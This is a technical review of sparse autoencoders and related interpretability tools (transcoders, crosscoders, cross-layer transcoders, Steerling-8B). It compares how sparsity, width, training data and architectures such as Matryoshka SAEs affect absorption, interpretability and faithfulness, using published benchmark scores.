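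Sparser SAEs do better on some other measures. In the 2024 first-letter study, the Gemma Scope latents that detected letters best came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and 50 to 100 in later layers. Sparser SAEs also tend to get higher automated interpretability scores. The best L0 may vary from latent to latent, since some latents on layer 12 seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. There is good evidence that a very low L0 causes mixing, but it is less certain that 200 is the right target.

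More training may not repair the damage from a low L0. In the 50-feature test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one SAE at an L0 of 2, raised it steadily to the correct 11 over 25,000 steps, and trained for another 5,000. Many latents were still wrong, but an SAE that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features. Increasing the sparsity penalty from zero, as in Anthropic's recipe, also brings L0 down to its final value, which seems safer than raising it.

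Lower error can come with worse features at other levels of sparsity too. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on artificial vectors made from 16,384 known features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose active latents one at a time by picking whichever best fits the remaining error, explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. Packing the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, led these SAEs to explain even more variance and recover the features less well. Their more flexible encoder seems to have exploited chance overlaps between directions. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstruction.

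### Latents spread along a curve

A third way to lower the loss involves features that a single direction can't represent, such as those that vary continuously around a circle. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on points on a circle and found that the SAEs could keep lowering their loss slightly by spreading dozens of latents around the circle.

Four latents, pointing in the positive and negative directions along two axes, are enough to rebuild every point. A point halfway between two of them needs both, however, and has a penalty of 1.41, while a latent pointing straight at it would have a penalty of 1. With $m$ evenly spaced latents and the best choice of activations, the average penalty is

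$$\frac{\tan(\pi/m)}{\pi/m}$$

This is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. An SAE's simple encoder can't quite match these values, but the reason for adding latents is the same. The extra latents divide one feature into ever smaller arcs and don't capture any new features.

Michaud and colleagues worked out when this would crowd out rarer features. As in their simpler model, the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$. The loss on a curved feature with $m$ latents is proportional to $m^{-b}$. A new latent goes wherever it lowers the total loss most. If $b$ is larger than $a$, the gains from the curve run out quickly, and the number of features found grows in proportion to width. If $b$ is smaller than $a$, the number of features found grows only as

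$$n^{(1+b)/(1+a)}$$

where $n$ is the width. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.05$, for example, ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features.

In one simulation, only the most common feature was curved, and every other feature needed a single latent. With 100 million latents, the simulated SAE found just 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to the one curved feature. The values above explain that number. At the best allocation, one more latent on the curve is worth as much as one more discrete feature:

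$$b\,m^{-(1+b)} = i^{-(1+a)}$$

Putting 97 million latents on the curve gives an $i$ of about 2.9 million.

The researchers doubt that real SAEs behave like this. Their best reason is that, in their own experiments, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension when a curved feature varied in strength as well as position. Features in language models probably vary in strength too. A latent can respond to only a small arc if its offset blocks activations from outside it, but an offset that suits weak activations would let strong ones through from a much wider arc.

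Real SAEs don't show clear signs of crowding either. If thousands of latents lay along one curve, many would point in almost the same direction as a neighbour. Few did in the Gemma Scope SAEs that Michaud and colleagues examined. Some of these SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they investigated, those neighbours were dead. The results for an image model were less reassuring because a sizeable share of latents were near-identical, though these could be duplicates.

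In two Gemma Scope SAEs, the firing frequency of latents fell as rank to the power −0.57 in one and −0.74 in the other. Michaud and colleagues take this to suggest an $a$ of about 0.5 to 0.7, which would allow crowding. But the exponent in their formula is $-(1+a)$, so these slopes would make $a$ negative, and crowding requires $a$ to be larger than $b$. They also warn that latent frequencies may not match feature frequencies, partly because of absorption, and they leave open whether crowding happens in practice.

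### A wrong objective or too much training

These arguments concern the best solution to the training objective, so they don't show that an SAE gets worse as training continues. Ordinary training starts from random directions, and an SAE may acquire its faults early and then only refine them. Stopping sooner helps only if the SAE had a better dictionary earlier in training than at the end. Otherwise an earlier checkpoint would have the same fault, and the remedy is a different L0 or a different design.

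The SAE that started at the correct features and drifted away is the clearest case of training making a dictionary worse. It shows that training can pull an SAE towards the wrong solution, but nobody can start a language-model SAE at the correct features.

Absorption should rise gradually during training. The latent for "short" has to exist before it can take over a case, and SAEs generally learn rarer features later. Absorption also lowers the loss less for rare words. In the two-feature example, the average loss initially falls at a rate of $\lambda q$ as $\delta$ increases, where $q$ is the frequency of the specific feature. Latents for common words should therefore take over their cases before latents for rare words do. Once most of the specific latents have formed, absorption should level off.

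There is little evidence on whether absorption rises during training in real SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues found that more data did not systematically reduce absorption, and that SAEs trained on less data often scored better than those trained on 500 million activations. This is compatible with a rise during training, but they compared separate SAEs instead of following one over time, and the number of updates is unclear. The 2024 first-letter study compared finished SAEs. Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks followed individual SAEs through training, but left out absorption because it measures one specific fault rather than overall quality.

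Another score in that audit, spurious correlation removal (SCR), did get worse with training. It fell when the test zeroed 500 latents. When the test zeroed only ten, it still fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Chanin attributes this to a flaw in the metric, arguing that a score that falls steadily during training must be measuring something other than quality.

That reasoning assumes that training improves an SAE, which is the question here. If longer training spread a concept over more latents, a sound metric would also fall. Chanin's separate test on artificial data is stronger evidence against SCR, because SAEs that matched the true features better got lower SCR scores when many latents were zeroed.

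Agreement between runs isn't enough to show that the features are improving. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable latents was still rising slowly at 10 billion tokens. But if absorption is part of the best solution, separate runs could converge on the same absorbed latents, and reproducibility would rise while the latents became less faithful to the features.

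## Is extra compute better spent on width or on a different architecture?

If longer training can't fix a faulty objective, spare compute may be better used to train a wider SAE or one with a different objective. Wider SAEs reconstruct activations better, but most designs separate concepts less well as they widen. Matryoshka SAEs mostly avoid the rise in absorption that comes with width, but they take about 50% longer to train.

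### SAEBench's width comparison

Karvonen and colleagues trained seven SAE designs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The designs were ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs; Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly; and P-annealing, which changes the sparsity penalty during training. Every SAE trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

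For SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rose with width in every design. Absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) fell in most designs but generally rose in Matryoshka SAEs.

The researchers suspect feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace a general one as the SAE gets wider. A latent for punctuation might split into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each of these is easy to describe, but anyone who wants to remove the concept of punctuation has to find them all. Bussmann and colleagues saw a related change in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did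 not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent.

SCR might also fall because the test usually zeroes 20 latents, which is 0.12% of the latents in a 16,000-latent SAE but only 0.03% in a 65,000-latent one. Karvonen and colleagues therefore varied the number from 5 to 500. Most designs still scored lower at the larger width, so the fixed number doesn't fully explain the fall. ReLU SAEs improved with width, but they started from the lowest scores of any design.

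Ghosh and colleagues give exact scores for their SAEs at the two larger widths. The SAEs were trained on 500 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and have about 80 active latents per token. Higher is better in every row.

| Measure | BatchTopK, 16,000 | BatchTopK, 65,000 | JumpReLU, 16,000 | JumpReLU, 65,000 | Matryoshka, 16,000 | Matryoshka, 65,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
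| Automated interpretability | 0.821 | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.813 | 0.849 | 0.820 |
| Absorption score | 0.907 | 0.750 | 0.865 | 0.729 | 0.993 | 0.980 |
| SCR | 0.354 | 0.261 | 0.325 | 0.255 | 0.459 | 0.433 |
| TPP | 0.039 | 0.019 | 0.045 | 0.022 | 0.130 | 0.091 |
| Sparse probing | 0.765 | 0.731 | 0.748 | 0.718 | 0.806 | 0.782 |
| RAVEL | 0.573 | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.560 | 0.607 |
| Unlearning | 0.065 | 0.168 | 0.090 | 0.133 | 0.034 | 0.062 |

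The results for loss recovered and absorption agree with SAEBench, but some of the others don't. Automated interpretability scores fell with width in two of the three designs, and in all three when about 160 latents were active. Most of these changes are small enough to be noise, so it is safer to conclude that quadrupling the width did little for this score.

SCR also fell in the Matryoshka SAEs, and the drop was larger with 160 active latents (from 0.442 to 0.352). It fell in all six ReLU settings too, the opposite of SAEBench's result for that design. Each score comes from one training run, so chance may explain part of the disagreement. The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts better as they widen is therefore weaker than the evidence that they resist absorption.

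### Too much width or too little training?

Karvonen and colleagues note that they held the number of training steps fixed, not the compute. Their widest SAEs used 16 times as much SAE compute as the narrowest, but had only 7,600 training tokens per latent, compared with 122,000 for the narrowest. Some of the harm attributed to width could therefore come from too little training.

Ghosh and colleagues varied both width and data, so their scores help separate the two effects. At 500 million activations, a 65,000-latent SAE has 7,600 activations per latent. That lies between a 16,000-latent SAE trained on 50 million (3,100 per latent) and one trained on 500 million (30,500). If only the data per latent mattered, the wide SAE should score between the two narrow ones. It scored below both on absorption and SCR in all four BatchTopK and JumpReLU settings. For example, with BatchTopK and 80 active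 latents, the narrow SAEs had absorption scores of 0.950 and 0.907, and the wide one had 0.750.

If wide SAEs were simply undertrained, more data should also help them catch up. The next table shows how far the 65,000-latent SAEs fell behind the 16,000-latent ones at each data budget, averaged over two sparsity levels for each design.

| Activations | Absorption, BatchTopK and JumpReLU | SCR, BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Absorption, Matryoshka | SCR, Matryoshka |
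|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| 50 million | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 500 million | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

For BatchTopK and JumpReLU, the wide SAEs fell further behind as the data grew, so short training seems to hide the harm from width. Karvonen and colleagues also reported in their December 2024 post that absorption increases with training time. The number of updates in the smaller-budget runs is uncertain, so the table is mainly evidence about the amount of data.

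Results from the Gemma Scope SAEs support the same conclusion on a larger scale. When Karvonen and colleagues tested the collection, loss recovered and automated interpretability rose with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse. The SAEs with a million latents trained on four times as much data as those with 16,000, but still had 16 times less data per latent, so this comparison alone can't rule out undertraining.

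Too little data does leave many of a wide SAE's latents unused. *ELROND* (2026) trained SAEs on 50,000 gradients from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, with 32 latents active at a time. Widening the SAE from 2,048 to 65,536 latents raised the number that were ever active from 1,497 to only 9,228, so the share in use fell from 73% to 14%. The paper uses the narrowest SAE.

Extra width can hurt reconstruction when the budget is small. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,000 latents on 25 million activations and SAEs with 65,000 latents on 5 million. The narrower SAEs scored better on loss recovered and absorption in all six BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka settings, though they should have taken slightly more SAE compute if the number of updates grew with the data.

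### Where width helps remove knowledge

Width seems to help with some forms of unlearning. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) fine-tuned four language models on questions about invented authors, then tried to make each model forget one author at a time. They trained ReLU SAEs of five widths at every layer, found the latents that responded more to the chosen author than to the others, and suppressed the top 50 to 500.

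The selectivity score is the increase in the model's loss on the chosen author divided by the increase in its loss on the authors it should remember. A score of 1 means both losses rose by the same amount.

| Model | 4,000 latents | 16,000 latents | 64,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) | 2.34 | 2.17 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium (345 million) | 2.55 | 2.62 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large (774 million) | 1.08 | 4.32 | 5.52 |
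| Llama 3.2 1B (1 billion) | 3.08 | 4.35 | 6.06 |

Hatua and colleagues suggest that wider SAEs better separate the latents for different authors, provided the model itself represents those authors separately. In GPT-2 Large, the overlap between latents active for the chosen author and those active for other authors fell from 0.90 to 0.47 among the 2,048 latents most specific to the chosen author. But in Llama, that overlap rose from 0.909 to 0.953 as the SAE widened from 4,000 to 16,000 latents, while selectivity improved, so better separation can't fully explain the improvement.

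Better reconstruction may also explain part of the difference. The experiment replaces the model's activations with the SAE's output, so reconstruction error harms the model's answers about every author and can pull the score towards 1. A wider SAE usually has less of this error. Running the same test with no latents suppressed would show how much the error matters.

The unlearning and RAVEL scores from Ghosh and colleagues also tended to rise with width. Karvonen and colleagues suggest why these tests can disagree with SCR. Pushing a few latents to strong values can change a model's behaviour even when a concept is spread over many latents, but setting latents to zero removes the concept only if researchers find all the latents that carry it. A wide SAE can therefore steer a model well and still isolate concepts poorly.

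### How Matryoshka training works

The Matryoshka SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B had 65,536 latents and five nested dictionaries, made up of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Each training step works as follows:

1. The encoder computes the activations of all 65,536 latents, and BatchTopK keeps the largest ones in the batch.
2. The decoder reconstructs each activation vector from its offset and the active latents among the first 2,048, and training records the squared error.
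3. The decoder adds the active latents from the next 4,096, and training records the error again. This continues until all five groups have contributed.
4. Training adds up the five errors with equal weight and updates the SAE to lower the total.

A latent in the first group affects all five errors, while a latent in the last group affects only one. The first group therefore has to hold latents that are useful on their own across many texts.

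The earlier example of "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Its activation vector is $p + c$, where $p$ stands for "starts with S", $c$ stands for the word itself, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. Suppose the smaller of two nested dictionaries contains the general latent, and the larger one adds the specific latent. If the general latent fires, the smaller dictionary reconstructs $p$ and misses only $c$, so the squared errors are 1 for the smaller dictionary and 0 for the larger. If the specific latent absorbs "starts with S", the smaller dictionary's reconstruction is zero, and the errors are 2 and 0. An ordinary SAE has only the full dictionary's error, which is 0 in both cases.

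Absorption can still reduce the overall loss if the active slot it frees lowers the error enough. The nested errors also don't prevent absorption when the general and specific latents are in the same group.

Training the small dictionaries to reconstruct well makes the full one somewhat less accurate. At an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs explained 70% of the variance in activations, against 72% for BatchTopK. But their absorption rate was 0.05 instead of 0.49, and they represented a first letter with one latent on average instead of three. At higher L0, the model's prediction loss was about as good with a Matryoshka SAE in place as with a BatchTopK SAE.

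Changing the weight on the small dictionaries moves the SAE along this trade-off. Bussmann and colleagues tested several versions with 65,000 latents and 200 million tokens. Weighting each error by the number of latents it adds brought the prediction loss close to BatchTopK's but made absorption and SCR worse. Using three groups instead of five had a similar effect. Using ten groups slightly reduced absorption but considerably lowered the scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability.

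In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than other designs above an L0 of 200, and their lead on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't ensure that separate runs find the same latents. In the earlier comparison, Matryoshka SAEs agreed less across seeds than the other SAE designs did.

### Designs that save compute

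Other designs aim to make SAEs cheaper. Switch SAEs, from Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the dictionary among several smaller TopK SAEs called experts. A small router network picks one expert for each activation vector, and only that expert runs. With $M$ latents in $N$ experts and activation vectors of length $d$, one training step on one vector takes about

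$$\frac{12\,M\,d}{N}$$

operations instead of $12Md$. On GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs often reached the same reconstruction error as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute. With the width fixed at 24,576 latents and up to 128 experts, they mostly outperformed ReLU SAEs while using up to 128 times fewer operations, but did slightly worse than TopK.

The main drawback of Switch SAEs is duplication, because different experts sometimes need the same latent. About 5 to 10% of latents had a near-copy elsewhere in the SAE, compared with almost none in TopK SAEs. Switch SAEs also did worse on the outputs of individual attention and MLP blocks than on the main stream of activations between layers. For one GPT-2 block, the Switch SAE recovered 0.701 of the loss, compared with 0.888 for the TopK SAE.

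At equal compute, Switch latents were about as easy to describe as TopK latents. Mudide and colleagues ran no other downstream tests, and they warn that duplicate latents might make it harder to steer a model. Removing a concept could mean finding its latent in several experts.

Total compute also falls by a smaller proportion than the SAE's compute. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model and 128,000 latents, cutting the SAE's compute tenfold would lower the total by only about 40%. Switch SAEs save the most when researchers reuse stored activations.

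*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) introduces HierarchicalTopK, which saves compute by replacing several training runs with one. Its training loss averages the reconstruction errors obtained with the strongest latent, the strongest two, and so on up to 128, so researchers can choose the number of active latents after training. HierarchicalTopK ranks the active latents separately for each token, whereas Matryoshka SAEs use the same fixed groups for every token.

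On Gemma-2-2B, one such SAE matched or beat separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained for 32, 64 and 128 active latents. A training step took 10.05 milliseconds, about 1% longer than with the team's own optimised TopK. Using one SAE therefore cuts SAE training by about two thirds for someone who needs all three sparsity levels, but not for someone who needs only one. Its automated interpretability score was almost the same with 128 active latents as with 32, while TopK and BatchTopK SAEs scored worse with more active latents. Balagansky and colleagues did not test how well the SAE isolates concepts.

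*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes an architecture that mainly saves storage. Each latent's direction has nonzero values only at a fixed subset of positions, so a direction that uses 64 of 512 positions has an eighth as many values to learn. Loss recovered stayed high on Pythia-70M, but the main experiment used only 4,096 latents and 200,000 training tokens, so it is weak evidence about large SAEs.

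*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) organises latents into groups called heads. Latents within a head fired together more often than latents in different heads, and training strengthened this pattern. These groups could help researchers find related latents, but the correlations don't show whether someone could remove a concept cleanly.

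### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a researcher has a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 16,000 latents, 80 of them active per token, trained on 50 million activations. Ghosh and colleagues' scores show what three changes would achieve. The compute column covers only the SAE and assumes the number of updates grows with the data.

| SAE | SAE compute | Loss recovered | Automated interpretability | Absorption score | SCR |
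|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.985 | 0.835 | 0.950 | 0.356 |
| Four times the width | 4 | 0.987 | 0.838 | 0.883 | 0.339 |
| Ten times the data | 10 | 0.987 | 0.821 | 0.907 | 0.354 |
| Matryoshka | about 1.5 | 0.984 | 0.851 | 0.982 | 0.460 |

With 160 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE lost its lead on absorption (0.976 against 0.981) but still scored higher on automated interpretability (0.831 against 0.778) and SCR (0.459 against 0.344).

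For describing latents, sparsity is the first thing to adjust because it requires no extra compute. In the 16,000-latent ReLU SAEs, the automated interpretability score rose from 0.712 to 0.849 as L0 fell from about 1,290 to 84, a much larger change than any from width. Extra width mainly provides more latents to describe, which is worth the compute when the aim is to cover rare concepts.

For isolating a concept, a Matryoshka SAE is the best use of extra compute. One with 65,000 latents, trained on only 5 million activations, had an absorption score of 0.925 and an SCR of 0.399. A BatchTopK SAE of the same width, trained on 500 million activations, had scores of 0.750 and 0.261. SCR is a disputed measure, but Matryoshka SAEs also had the best latents in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests on artificial data with known features. For steering a model or suppressing particular knowledge, a wider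 SAE is also worth trying.

If the goal is faithful reconstruction, raising L0 (the number of active latents) takes less compute than adding width. At 500 million activations, doubling L0 in the 16,000-latent BatchTopK SAE raised loss recovered from 0.987 to 0.992, while quadrupling the width raised it to 0.990. If the SAE has to stay sparse, extra compute is best spent on width, with enough data to train the new latents. A Switch SAE can provide that width with less compute when training the SAE takes more compute than producing the activations.

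## Do transcoders, crosscoders and models built to be interpretable behave the same way?

An SAE rebuilds an activation vector from that same vector. Related models predict something else, such as the output of a layer, and a few language models have interpretable parts that are trained with the rest of the network. The main studies of transcoders, crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders report usefulness only for finished models, so they can't show whether usefulness levels off before the loss does. Guide Labs, which trains language models to use labelled concepts, comes closest to testing this, but two of its four measures are part of the training loss.

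### Transcoders

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, then processes each token separately. A transcoder is a sparse imitation of the MLP. It reads the vector $x$ that enters the MLP and predicts the vector $y$ that comes out, using only a few active latents. Apart from any sparsity penalty, its loss is

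$$\lVert y - (W_d f(x) + b_d) \rVert_2^2$$

A transcoder's loss measures how well it reproduces a computation, whereas an SAE's loss measures how well it copies a vector. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) found transcoders at least as good as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability in tests on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

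*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) adds a skip connection, a linear map from $x$ to the prediction, so the latents don't have to approximate the linear part of the MLP. This map can lower the loss even if the latents don't improve, so comparing the losses of transcoders with and without it doesn't show which has better latents.

For each language model, the SAEs and transcoders were trained on the same 8 billion tokens, with 32 active latents. The SAEs reconstructed the MLP's output. Detection is an automated interpretability score. The last three columns show how much the language model's prediction loss rises when the SAE's or transcoder's output replaces the MLP's.

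| Model and width | Detection, SAE | Detection, transcoder | Detection, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, transcoder | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 33,000 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 131,000 | 71.7% | – | 79.4% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 131,000 | 75.8% | – | 79.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

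On Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder had more explainable latents than the SAE but damaged the model's predictions more, almost twice as much with 64 active latents (1.46% against 0.79%). Someone choosing between them by prediction loss would have picked the SAE, which was less interpretable. But transcoders were no better than SAEs on absorption and about the same on sparse probing. Paulo and colleagues argue that a transcoder only changes the training target, so it can't fix inefficiencies in how SAEs learn.

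Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, compared SAEs and transcoders on a problem with a known answer. They trained a small language model on children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can fire on any token, so the MLP's output is exactly a sum of eight known directions. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of these MLPs with identical settings, including 8,192 latents with eight active at a time.

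The transcoder's normalised error was 0.010, and the SAE's was 0.038. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's output direction and the nearest latent's was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. Random directions would score no more than about 0.27 in this 256-dimensional space. The SAE had enough latents to represent every neuron's output direction, but it reached a low error with mostly wrong directions.

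The transcoder has an advantage in this test because it receives the input that determines which neurons fire, while the SAE must infer which ones fired from their summed output. The transcoder also has the same form as the MLP it imitates, but it kept its lead when the researchers switched both methods to BatchTopK or Matryoshka training. The researchers show the error throughout training but the similarity to the true directions only at the end, so it is unknown whether a transcoder's directions keep improving after its error flattens, as an SAE's do.

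### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder is an SAE that works on several activation vectors at once, either from different layers of one model or from different models. Each latent has a separate direction for each layer or model it writes to, and the loss sums the reconstruction errors across them. A feature that persists through four layers can then have one latent instead of four. The summed loss can hide differences between layers, and layers with large activations would dominate it if researchers did not rescale the activations first.

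A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) imitates all of a model's MLPs together. Each latent reads the activations at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ holds the latent activations at layer $\ell'$, the prediction for layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_d^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

and the loss in Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, is

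$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell, i} \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert w_i^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

where $w_i^{\ell}$ joins all the directions that latent $i$ at layer $\ell$ writes and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so this penalty is closer to a count of active latents than the L1 penalty is.

The Anthropic researchers trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest runs used about 3 billion and 16 billion tokens, respectively. They estimate that training a CLT on one H100 chip would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with 2 million latents and 1 billion tokens, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model, with 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens.

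These runs are short for the number of latents. In the largest CLT on the research model, with 88 latents active per token on average, the average latent fired about 26,000 times during training. In the Haiku CLT, with 235 active, it fired about 125,000 times. In an SAE with 16,000 latents and 80 active, the average latent fires 244,000 times in the first 50 million tokens, by which point many SAEBench scores were close to their final values. The CLT figures assume that the reported L0 covers all layers together. The comparison suggests that large CLTs could gain from more training, but nobody has published a test.

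### Explanation quality in "Circuit Tracing"

Anthropic uses cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to draw attribution graphs, which show how latents influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. Whatever the CLT fails to reconstruct appears in the graph as an error node with no explanation.

Most measures improved as the CLTs grew: reconstruction error fell, and scores on two automated measures of interpretability rose. The largest CLT was also tested by substituting it for the research model's MLPs, on prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of them. In larger CLTs, more of the influence in the graphs passed through latents instead of error nodes. Adding latents increased this share substantially, but with diminishing returns. Switching from a separate transcoder for each layer to a CLT helped more than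 adding latents did. With the same training compute, CLTs were better than separate transcoders on some measures and about the same on others.

Faithfulness to the model's own mechanisms did not improve with dictionary size. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in the real model and made the same change in the CLT-based version used for the graphs. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The match got worse over later layers and was slightly worse for the largest dictionaries. Errors in the size of the effects also grew with dictionary size. The researchers suspect that these errors come from treating the model's normalisation steps as fixed in the CLT-based version, in which case the latents may not be the cause.

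Lower error therefore came with slightly worse results on a test that matters to anyone relying on the graphs. But the number of training steps rose almost in proportion to the number of latents, so the study can't separate the effects of longer training and greater width. It compares finished CLTs of different sizes and doesn't track loss and explanation quality during a single run.

The sparsity penalty could explain some unfaithfulness. Suppose latent A at layer 1 causes the MLP at layer 2 to add direction B. Separate transcoders need an active latent at each layer to reproduce this, but a CLT can use one latent at layer 1 that writes to both layers' outputs. The CLT has the same error with one active latent instead of two, so its loss is lower. But the graph no longer shows that A caused the layer 2 MLP to add B.

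*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model with known logic, where CLTs turned chains of several steps into sums of single steps. It also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. Ameisen and colleagues themselves describe a possible case. On a prompt about capitals, separate transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other across layers, but the CLT's graph omitted this. On one such prompt, the CLT also cut the average path length from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Shorter paths are easier to read, but they aren't necessarily the ones the model used.

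### Gemma Scope 2

The largest public collection that covers all these types is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released for the Gemma 3 models. The technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, lists these sizes:

| Type | Layers | Width | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Every layer | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 |
| Transcoder | Every layer | 16,000 to 256,000 | 10 to 150 |
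| Crosscoder | Four layers together | 64,000 to 1 million | 50 or 150 |
| CLT | All layers, two smallest models only | 256,000 or 512,000 | 50 or 150 |

The paper gives no token totals. It says the team largely kept the training method of the first collection, and *Gemma Scope* (2024) used 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE. With the new batch size of 4,096, a run of 4 billion tokens would take about 977,000 steps. The sparsity penalty reaches full strength only after 50,000 steps, or 205 million tokens. At 50 million tokens, the point of the SAEBench plateau, a Gemma Scope 2 SAE would have only about a quarter of its final penalty, so a stopping point found with one training recipe can't be assumed to work for another.

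McDougall and colleagues initialized each crosscoder and CLT with latents from finished single-layer models, skipping latents that seemed to repeat a concept from an earlier layer. They then lowered the target L0 gradually over 50,000 steps. A multi-layer model's own token count would understate how much training its latents had received, because it would exclude the single-layer training.

The paper reports that one crosscoder's decoder directions drift from their starting values during training but stay fairly similar to them. The researchers take this as a sign that the single-layer latents were good approximations. The similarity could also mean that training rarely moves latents far from where they start. SAEs can reach a low error even when their directions are held close to random ones, so staying near the start is weak evidence that the latents were good.

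The paper's other evaluations cover finished models, so they don't show when usefulness stops improving during a run. Wider SAEs with more active latents reconstructed activations better, with little effect on automated interpretability. Skip connections lowered the error of both transcoders and CLTs at a given L0. The collection includes extra random seeds for one setting of each model type at selected layers, so researchers can check how reproducible crosscoders and CLTs are without training their own.

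### Steerling-8B and its four measures

Guide Labs builds the interpretable parts into the language model. Its Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, and generates text by filling in masked tokens. Just before the output, a concept module rewrites the model's internal vector as

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of directions for about 33,000 labelled concepts, $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum for concepts without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The score for each possible output token is a linear function of $\bar{h}$, so it splits exactly into contributions from the three parts.

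The training loss described by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}$$

The first rewards predicting text. The reconstruction term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ trains the unlabelled concepts to capture what the labelled ones miss. The other two terms are also among the company's four measures of interpretability, which it computes on held-out text:

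| Measure | What it measures | Part of the training loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Error in predicting which labelled concepts a chunk of text contains | Yes |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | How strongly $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$ vary together | Yes |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | Share of the output score that comes from $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$ instead of $\varepsilon$ | Indirectly, since $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ pushes $\varepsilon$ towards zero |
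| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | A language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words a concept promotes match its label | No |

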